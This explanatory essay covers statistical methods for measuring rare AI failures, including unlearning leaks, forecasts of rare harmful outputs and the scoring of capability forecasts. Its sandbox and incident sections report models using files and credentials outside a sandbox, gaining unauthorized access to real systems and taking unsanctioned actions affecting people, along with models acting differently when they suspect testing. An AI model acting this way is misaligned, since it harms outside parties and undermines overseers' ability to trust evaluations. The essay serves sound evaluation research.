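Developers sometimes try to remove particular information, such as private details or copyrighted text, from a trained model. This is called unlearning. Even one rare output can matter here, because a password is no longer secret once it has leaked. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model appeared to have forgotten them under greedy decoding, but it still gave correct answers when its answers were sampled. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on the chance of a leak was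 above 10%.

They calculated that limit with the exact binomial method, which also works when there are some failures. With 3 leaks in 10,000 answers, the measured rate is 0.03% and the 95% upper limit is 0.078%. They also propose a limit for leaks that come in degrees, such as the share of a secret text that an answer reproduces. It covers every cut-off at once, but it's weak for rare events. With 1,024 answers, it can't go below 3.8%, even if no answer leaks anything. A tester who decides beforehand how much leakage counts as a failure can instead use the exact binomial limit, which would be 0.3% if none of the 1,024 answers failed.

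Greedy decoding sometimes estimates the average accurately. In a test on biographies of invented authors, the average leakage from two unlearning methods matched their greedy scores, but the sampled answers varied considerably around that average. For one question, Scholten and colleagues found pairs of methods with identical greedy scores but very different spreads, much as forecasters X and Y had identical hit rates. Safety training gave a similar result. Three small models mostly looked safe under greedy decoding on 100 harmful requests, but it consistently underestimated how toxic their sampled replies were.

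Scholten and colleagues propose training the model to vary its answers less when a question touches on the forgotten material, and using greedy decoding whenever the model is confident enough. This makes the greedy test more accurate because the model then rarely gives anything other than its most likely answer. *Leak@k* (2025) objects that good unlearning should keep the variety and still never produce the sensitive words. It also shows that once the model happens to draw the first fragment of a secret, the remaining fragments become much more probable, so an unlikely first step can lead to a full leak. When *Leak@k* appeared, most evaluations of unlearning still relied on greedy decoding because it gives the same result every time.

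### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A small test can reveal more if the tester measures the probability that each query will produce the failure being tested for. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the query's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A thousand queries sent once each may produce no failures, even if their elicitation probabilities range from one in a billion to one in a hundred.

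Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, use these probabilities to forecast three quantities:

- the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n queries
- the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold
- the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one bad output if the model answers each of the n queries once

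The worst-query risk matters most if an attacker can find the most effective query and repeat it. The aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is likely to elicit the behaviour. A thousand queries that each elicit it 0.1% of the time have a 63% chance of producing it at least once.

The forecasts rest on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of only three shapes, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect the shape called Gumbel. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score

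ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. If the tail is Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b, for high scores. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. A deployment of n queries should contain about one from the top 1/n, so they set aψ + b equal to ln(1/n), solve for ψ, and convert the result back to a probability.

Suppose the elicitation probability that one test query in 100 exceeds is 10⁻⁶, and the one that a single query in 1,000 exceeds is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third, while the number of queries grew tenfold. A straight line in ψ means that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase:

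| Queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

The worst query in the test would almost never cause a failure, but the worst of a million queries would cause one about once in 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their versions without safety training. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. To save computation, most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which requires only a single run of the model. This let them measure probabilities far too small to estimate by sampling, but it misses responses that give the same information in different words.

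Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tried, the share was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. These last two figures imply that the other 28% of forecasts missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. A reader who sees only the 86% would not expect errors that large.

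The Gumbel method still did better than a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores, which had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. The bell curve also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Some error is unavoidable, because the worst query in a deployment is partly a matter of luck. Even if a forecaster knew the exact elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds on average, the worst of n queries would be above it 63% of the time.

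Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve. In a more realistic check, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would produce the keyword in more than half of the model's replies. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, with 100,000 different sets of instructions in place of the hostile queries. But a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do when acting freely.

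The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, which fails if an attacker adapts to the model. The test must also be large enough for its top ten scores to lie in the straight part of the tail, and with only ten points, one unusual query can change the line's slope. Jones and colleagues could check forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight out to billions of queries.

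### Estimating rates too low to sample

Jones and colleagues note that measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Importance sampling is a standard way to reduce this. The tester draws from an altered distribution where failures are common, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 draws and an altered version fails half the time, with each bad output 5,000 times as likely as in the original. The tester counts each failure as 1/5,000 of a failure. In 500 draws, the altered version will fail about 250 times, which gives an estimated failure rate for the original model of (250/5,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000.

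The method is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct, but a single estimate can easily be too low. Suppose half of the model's failures are of a kind that the altered version produces only once in a million draws. Nearly every test of 500 draws will include none of them and give half the true rate. About one test in 2,000 will include one and give an estimate of around 10%, which is a thousand times too high. These rare overestimates keep the average correct, but a tester who runs the method once will almost certainly get the low figure.

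*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares several methods for estimating how often a random input makes a model output a particular token, or word fragment. The models had one, two or four layers and were set to always output their most probable next token, so the randomness came from the input text. The tests used eight kinds of random text, and each method could run the model 65,536 times, which is too few for plain sampling to find most of the tokens even once.

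Two of their methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that trigger the token. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its output, and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would make the token the model's most likely output. QLD doesn't need to find an input that triggers the token.

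Importance sampling scored best in Wu and Hilton's results, followed by QLD. But before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero and their score couldn't handle zeros. Nobody has the true probabilities when testing a real model. Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates, using the loss described earlier for very small probabilities, which allows zeros. In their tests, importance sampling often failed to find any triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned zero.

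Wu and Hilton also give a theoretical reason to keep working on methods that don't search. If a model computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to scramble its input beyond recovery, finding an input that gives one particular hash is practically impossible. But the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating all hashes as equally likely. A search could fail in the same way on a model that misbehaves only when it sees a hard-to-guess trigger.

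Parulekar and Liu's method, GA-AMLS, uses multilevel splitting, which breaks one very unlikely event into a series of moderately unlikely ones. If one in ten of the remaining cases reaches each new level, six levels are enough to estimate a probability of one in a million. GA-AMLS starts with a population of activations and measures how far the target token is from ranking first. It discards the activations that are furthest away, copies the rest, moves the copies at random, and repeats until the token ranks first. Multiplying the shares that survived each round gives the estimate.

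The methods tend to err in different directions:

| Method | Usual error for very rare outputs |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | zero, unless the sample is very large |
| Importance sampling over inputs | too low, often zero |
| QLD | too high, most of all for the rarest outputs |
| GA-AMLS | closer on average, but scattered and sometimes far too low |

QLD errs because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, so some of the combinations it creates would never occur. GA-AMLS moves its copies according to a simple distribution fitted to real activations, and its worst underestimates came when that distribution had the wrong tail. Either method can also count activations that no actual text would produce. An auditor could sensibly use the table to choose two methods that err in opposite directions and run both. If their estimates agree, the auditor can have more confidence in both, though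 the evidence so far comes only from tiny models and single tokens.

Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling to larger models and whole replies. They made an unsafe copy of each model by "steering" it, which means calculating the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless examples, then adding that difference to its activations. They then drew replies from the unsafe copy and corrected for the steering. Estimates from 1,000 steered replies generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary ones, and 500 were enough for failure rates of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

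This comparison left out every request for which the 10,000 ordinary replies included no failures, so the method's smallest estimates remain unchecked. One of them was 5 in a trillion, for Phi-4. Even a correct low estimate for one wording is very weak evidence about how a model will respond to other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. Phi-4's estimate for the worst rewording of the same request was 0.15%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for that request went from zero to 14%.

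They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, with good results. But they divided the rewordings at random, so most of the requests in the second group closely resembled ones already tested. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. It has been tried only on single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering.

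### Outside the sandbox

Tests of the most advanced models usually report a simple share of cases. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* gave results from a test in which Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the model. The test measured how often a model used files, or credentials such as passwords, from outside it:

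| Model | Share of scenarios | Most likely answer | How often that answer is right | Chance of at least one case in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | does not | 96.9% | 47% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | does not | 96.7% | 49% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | does not | 61% | over 99.9% |

The most likely answer for a randomly drawn scenario is "does not" for all three models, even though Mythos 5 broke out of its limits more than twelve times as often as Mythos 5.2. Two forecasters who had predicted 3.1% and 39% for Mythos 5.2 would both have had a hit rate of 96.9%, but their log scores would have been 0.20 and 0.73 bits.

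*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reported the improvement. The improvement over Mythos 5 is large enough that a few dozen scenarios would show it. If the scenarios are independent, each model would need about 62,000 of them for the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% to equal two standard errors, so those two models should count as tied unless the test was that large.

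A rate of 3.1% could mean that the model breaks out every time in 3.1% of scenarios, or that it does so 3.1% of the time in every scenario. In the first case, developers could find the dangerous scenarios and fix the model's behaviour in them. In the second, the most likely behaviour would be safe in every scenario, and only repeated runs would reveal the risk. Publishing the results of several runs per scenario would show which is closer to the truth.

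The rate in real use is harder to judge, because the model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In a separate set of audits, Anthropic's reviewers examined the model's internal activity and concluded that this suspicion had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company's report for giving almost no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour.

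A rough calculation shows why that matters. Suppose the 43% applied to the sandbox scenarios too, and suspicion kept the model from breaking out in all of those cases. The 3.1% would then have come entirely from the other 57% of scenarios, where the rate would be 5.4%. Without suspicion, the model's overall rate would also be 5.4% if it behaved the same way in the suspicious cases, but 46% if it broke out in every one of them. Suspicion could also have the opposite effect, since a model that thinks nothing is real may take more risks.

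### Counting incidents in a laboratory's records

Developers can also search their records for past failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

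Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in some transcripts with internet access that it had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, or about one in 120 million.

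The second figure is about 2,600 times lower than the first, but the models were no safer. Most of the added transcripts came from settings where such an incident was unlikely or impossible. Even one in 47,000 may understate the rate in the situation that mattered, because all four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. It would be most useful to divide the number of incidents by the number of runs in which the model had a real chance to reach someone else's system.

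The wider search is reassuring mainly about how many other incidents the records contain. It found all four known cases, but this is weak evidence that it would find an unknown one. A search that catches only half of all incidents would catch all four about 6% of the time, and the 95% lower limit on this search's success rate is 47%. A better check would be to hide some artificial incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

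The denominator is much clearer for a security test that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 43 times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of those runs, or 21% (exact 95% confidence interval 10% to 36%, if the runs were independent). The most likely outcome of a run was still no such action, and at a 21% rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing none.

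The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the newer Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards against misuse on Fable. A rate measured without safeguards therefore can't be taken as the rate for the product most people use. Anyone publishing a rate should also report which safeguards were on, how much access the model had and how many runs the rate is based on.

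## Scoring forecasts of dangerous capabilities

Testers can rerun a model thousands of times to learn how often it fails, but AI reaches a given capability for the first time only once. Nobody can rerun 2025 to count how often an AI would have outperformed expert virologists. A scorer therefore has to pool forecasts about different capabilities, and the result depends on how closely those capabilities are linked.

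Suppose ten independent questions ask whether AI will reach ten different capabilities by the end of a year. Forecaster A gives each one a 5% chance and forecaster B gives each one 20%. Four of them arrive. Both forecasters' top answer was "no" every time, so both have a hit rate of 60%, but the other measures separate them:

| | A (5% each) | B (20% each) | 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.3625 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
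| Log score (bits) | 1.77 | 1.12 | 1 |
| Expected number of arrivals | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Chance of four or more | 0.1% | 12% | 83% |

A's Brier score is (4 × 0.95² + 6 × 0.05²)/10 = 0.3625, and B's is (4 × 0.8² + 6 × 0.2²)/10 = 0.28. Each arrival was four times as likely under B's forecast as under A's, and each non-arrival was 0.95/0.8 = 1.1875 times as likely under A's as under B's. Together, the ten outcomes were 4⁴/1.1875⁶, or about 91, times as likely under B's forecasts. Someone who had thought A ten times as likely as B to be right should now favour B by about nine to one.

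B still did worse than a person who said 50% to everything, but that could be bad luck. Four or more arrivals would happen 12% of the time if B's forecasts were right, compared with about 0.1% of the time if A's were.

### One cause behind many surprises

The factor of 91 depends on the ten questions being independent. Suppose instead that A and B agree that AI progress this year will be either fast or slow. In a fast year each capability has a 41% chance of arriving, and in a slow year it has a 1% chance. A puts the chance of a fast year at 10%, which gives each capability a 0.1 × 41% + 0.9 × 1% = 5% chance. B puts it at 47.5%, which gives each capability a 20% chance.

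A and B submit the same numbers as before and get the same scores. But four arrivals are almost impossible in a slow year, so the outcomes are mainly evidence that the year was fast. B gave a fast year 4.75 times the probability that A did, so the evidence for B falls from 91:1 to 4.75:1. A single arrival in the original example would have given 4:1.

A list of ten separate probabilities can't show which of these two views a forecaster holds. A gives a 0.1% chance of four or more arrivals if A thinks the questions are independent, but a 6.4% chance if A thinks in terms of fast and slow years. This difference is large, and it concerns the case that would worry a safety team most, in which several dangerous capabilities arrive together. A scorer can record the difference by also asking how many of the ten will arrive.

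Real capabilities seem to move together. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that models' scores on mathematics and computer-use tests correlate with their scores on tests of AI research skill, perhaps because all reflect one underlying level of capability. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, traces many of his misses to a single mistake. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old and new trends. The faster trend held, so many of his forecasts were too low at once.

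Forecasting a score midway between the two trends was itself a mistake. If a test score will reach about 30% on one trend and 90% on the other, a narrow forecast around 60% gives little probability to either score. A forecaster who is unsure which trend will hold should put some probability around 30%, some around 90%, and less in between.

### Forecasts made in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament supplies some of the best evidence, because its organizers wrote the questions in 2022, before anyone knew the answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions had outcomes when the institute reviewed them. Four concerned AI performance: three tests (MATH, on competition mathematics; MMLU, on academic subjects; and QuALITY, on understanding long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI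 systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups gave what happened less than an even chance every time:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Top-answer scoring would mark both groups wrong on gold by 2025, without distinguishing between them. The log score gives superforecasters a penalty of 5.4 bits and experts 3.5, because the experts gave the outcome about 3.7 times the probability. Multiplying each group's probabilities across all four questions raises this ratio to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that figure is valid only if the questions are independent, and progress in language models drove all of them.

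The three test results also need more careful interpretation than the Olympiad result. Their percentages appear to be the chance of a score at least as high as the one AI reached. If so, the threshold for each test was set by the outcome. A calibrated forecaster's percentages of this kind would average about 50% over many questions, so 9.7% is low, but it doesn't mean that four ordinary yes-or-no forecasts failed.

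The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. So the tournament's forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

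### Biology and cybersecurity

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters about biological risk for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already matched that team by April 2025.

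*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while individual expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The mistake also matters for risk forecasts, because the median expert expected the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic to rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI reached the top team's level.

Those median dates can't show who was most surprised. Two experts could both have had a median of 2032, but if one had given arrival by April 2025 a 2% chance and the other 15%, their log penalties would be 5.6 and 2.7 bits.

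The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* covers forecasts of a randomized trial in which the organization Active Site tested whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, which suggests that the models had helped less than they expected. Because doing well on a written test and helping a novice in the lab are different capabilities, forecasters can underestimate the first while overestimating the second.

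Epoch AI reviewed a survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025. For cybersecurity, respondents forecast the best score on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. The best score was 35% when they answered. Their median forecast for the end of the year was 62%, and the actual score was 82%. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would draw scrutiny, which would have kept the recorded score down without changing what the models could do.

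The survey also asked about a laboratory's own evaluations. OpenAI's safety framework at the time rated each type of risk as low, medium, high or critical, and respondents gave the chance that each rating would rise during 2025:

| Change in OpenAI's rating | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | yes |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | yes |
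| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | none, because OpenAI dropped the category |

Top-answer scoring marks the median forecaster right on two of the three questions, but the average Brier score is 0.2575 and the average log score is 1.03 bits, both slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Three linked questions are far too few to judge any forecaster, and the company being forecast also decided the answers. Question writers can't prevent a company from dropping a category, but they can name a substitute test in advance in case it does.

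Half of these respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, yet the group's benchmark forecasts were close overall. Results were above the median forecast on four of the five benchmarks, two of them only slightly, and below it on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair (80.9% against a forecast of 88%). If each result had an even chance of landing above the median, four or more of five would do so 19% of the time.

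### A Millennium Problem in 2026

In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the proof shows the equations can sometimes "blow up". About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

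Other forecasts had been lower or later. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054.

The scores of these forecasts depend on what counts as "solved". The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In the same institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030. The question required a ruling by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes and waits at least two years after a solution is published, so only a solution published by the end of 2025 could count by the end of 2027.

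The 2027 question should therefore resolve as "no", even though AI produced a proof in 2026. Mayland's 2% will get an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004. If the question had asked only for a correct proof, the same forecast would have scored 0.96. Mayland read the rules well, but his 2% is not evidence that he foresaw the pace of AI progress. Todd calls his own 7% "woefully off", but it would also score well under the Clay rule. The 5% for 2026 would score badly only on a question that asked for the proof itself.

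### Underestimation or hindsight?

Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a forecaster is calibrated, and gives the other 10% to the possibility that events the forecaster puts at 5% happen 20% of the time. If one such event happens, the probability that the forecaster is miscalibrated in this way rises from 10% to 31%, because the event was four times as likely in that case. Three such events would raise it to 88% if they were independent, but might leave it not far above 31% if they had a single cause.

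This calculation assumes that the reader didn't go looking for surprises. Among 100 calibrated forecasts of 5%, about five events will happen, and anyone who publishes just those five will have a striking list of failures. Such lists seldom include low forecasts for events that didn't happen. The Metaculus users clearthis and Caracoa, in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, asked whether this would happen before July 2025. The median of 73 forecasters was 1%, and it didn't happen. The low forecast did well here, on the same capability that surprised forecasters 14 months later.

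There is a good case that the underestimation is real. The tournament's questions date from 2022, so nobody chose them because AI had done surprisingly well. Todd's formal forecasts answered questions set by the expert panel, and he scores his misses along with his successes. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that. Both forecasts were higher than most other people's. Three of the five outcomes fell within the ranges he had given, and his other two forecasts were much too low.

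However, Alexander reports that some experts don't see a problem, and parts of the record support them. Respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated public concern about AI. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

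*Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) offers a cleaner test because it reports on all ten forecasts its author made in January 2026, five at about 80% and five at about 20%. It finds that by mid-August AI had clearly achieved two of the 80% tasks and probably a third. AI had not clearly achieved any of the 20% tasks, although the author thought it had met one in spirit, which was to write a publishable mathematics paper. A calibrated forecaster would expect AI to achieve four of the 80% tasks and one of the 20% tasks by the end of the year, so these counts look unremarkable. The author nonetheless judges that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The author also admits choosing tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

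The choice of questions can change how accurate forecasters appear, even when every forecast in the sample is genuine. In an older analysis, Metaculus disputed a claim that its forecasters did little better than chance on AI. The claim relied on a Brier score of 0.237 for some of the platform's AI questions. On all 64 yes-or-no AI questions that had resolved, the score was 0.207. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, so the forecasters' advantage over that baseline was more than three times as large on the full set as on the smaller sample. Metaculus also simulated outcomes from its own forecasts and found that, if perfectly calibrated, they would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

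On the evidence so far, forecasters underestimated progress on mathematics, programming and written tests of expert knowledge between 2022 and 2026. But the misses mostly share one cause, so they amount to a few independent errors at most, and they are weak evidence about forecasts of AI's effects outside such tests. A better check would be to collect, before anyone looks at the outcomes, every forecast of around 5% that a panel made. If 100 such forecasts were calibrated and independent, there would be only about a 3% chance that ten or more of the events would happen. Forecasts made after the faster trend became clear should count separately. Todd thinks his own forecasts have been more accurate since the end of 2025.

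### Ledgers of hits and misses

Some public records reach the opposite conclusion, that AI forecasts are mostly hype. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects prominent predictions and marks each "hit" or "missed". By 4 September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 entries. The only hit was an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025, the subject of a bet between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. The four misses included Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, and Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

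The ledger usefully states how it will grade each claim, links to dated evidence and excludes unsettled predictions from the total. But its headline figure, that 20% of settled forecasts came true, can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident. If five people each gave a different event a 20% chance and one of the five events happened, their forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. Winning a bet also doesn't show that someone thought the event was likely. A person offered nine-to-one odds on an event should accept if they think its chance is above 10%, so a winning bet could reflect a belief of 15% or 95%.

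Selection also affects the ledger, which records the predictions that get the most attention. People seldom make headlines by giving something a 15% chance or expecting slow progress. Participants in the tournament answered a fixed list of questions, so its results also include people who doubted that AI would win gold. The ledger can make AI forecasters look too excited while the tournament makes them look too cautious, even if both records are accurate.

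Scoring a forecast as "missed" also gives a three-month delay the same score as a twenty-year delay. Todd found that readers would have done well to expect what AI company leaders predicted within six months to take six to 18 months. Someone planning a defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks would much rather have a forecast six months early than one five years late, and scoring the whole distribution of dates can reflect that preference.

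### Scoring a date that hasn't arrived

Most forecasts of dangerous capabilities have to be scored before the capability arrives. If a scorer includes only capabilities that have already arrived, people who expected everything early will look best, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) addresses this problem in forecasts of floods and strong winds for the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. "Right-censoring" means that for some cases the scorer knows only that the event had not happened by a certain time, called the horizon.

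Their solution for full probability forecasts is to score only what the horizon lets everyone see. Let F(s) be the forecast probability that the event happens by time s, t the time it actually happens, and τ the horizon. The threshold-weighted CRPS is then

∫₀^τ (F(s) − 1{t ≤ s})² ds.

If the event hasn't happened by the horizon, the second term is zero and the score reduces to the integral of F(s)². The log version gives the usual penalty for the probability at t if the event has happened, and −log(1 − F(τ)) if it hasn't. Both scores are proper, and forecasters don't have to say how the remaining probability divides between "later" and "never".

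Suppose forecaster C gives a capability a 6% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027 and 13% in 2028, while D gives it 2% in each year. The horizon is the end of 2028. With yearly forecasts, the CRPS becomes a sum of three Brier scores, one for each year-end. C's running totals are 6%, 21% and 34%, so if the capability hasn't arrived, C scores 0.06² + 0.21² + 0.34² = 0.163. Lower is better:

| By the end of 2028 | C, CRPS | D, CRPS | C, log score | D, log score |
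|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived in 2027 | 1.063 | 1.806 | 2.74 bits | 5.64 bits |
| Not yet arrived | 0.163 | 0.006 | 0.60 bits | 0.09 bits |

If C's probabilities are right, there is a 66% chance that the capability won't have arrived by then, in which case D will lead on both scores. C leads by more in the other cases, so C does better on average, by 0.109 on the CRPS. An early score for one capability will therefore often favour the forecaster who expected it too late, and correcting this requires scoring a set of capabilities with different causes. The scorer should also fix the horizon in advance, because waiting for a surprising arrival and scoring everyone right after it makes the horizon depend on the outcome.

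A linear score, which gives credit in proportion to the probability placed on the date that occurred, is improper because it rewards people for shifting probability onto the dates they think most likely. It therefore has much of the same problem as top-answer scoring. Taggart and colleagues simulated the failure times of 10,000 products and compared a forecaster who gave the correct distribution with one who expected failures too soon and with too little uncertainty. The second forecaster did better under the linear score (−0.670 against −0.502, where lower is better), while the correct forecaster did better under both the CRPS and the log score.

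Many forecasters give only a summary, such as a median or an average date. A scorer can still use a median by replacing any date beyond the horizon with the horizon itself, then measuring the error. With a horizon of January 2030, a median of 2032 for the virology test becomes January 2030, about five years later than the actual date. A median of 2060 gets the same score because it also becomes January 2030.

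Taggart and colleagues prove that scoring forecasts of the average date doesn't work. The average depends on how late the late cases are, which nobody can observe by the horizon. If a forecaster moves a 10% chance from 2040 to 2440, the average shifts by 40 years, but nothing that happens before 2030 could show whether the change was right.

A question's date range can also hide differences between early forecasts. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when an AI will settle a Millennium Problem and have the work published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. The 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance that it would happen before 2030. But the range starts in January 2030, so someone who expected 2026 would enter the same forecast as someone who expected 2029, and their scores could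 not show which of them was right. Questions about dangerous capabilities need their finest date divisions in the next few years, when a warning would be most useful.

### What the EU code and company policies ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, allows probabilities in capability forecasts but doesn't require them. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models must define tiers of risk and estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

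A scorer can't evaluate a bare range such as "2027 to 2029", because the developer might mean that the date is almost certain to fall inside it or only fairly likely to. The developer can solve this by stating that the ends are the 10th and 90th percentiles, and Taggart and colleagues show that a scorer can evaluate such ranges even before the event happens. It would be better to give the probability that the event will have happened by the end of each of the next several years, since a range doesn't show where within it the risk is concentrated.

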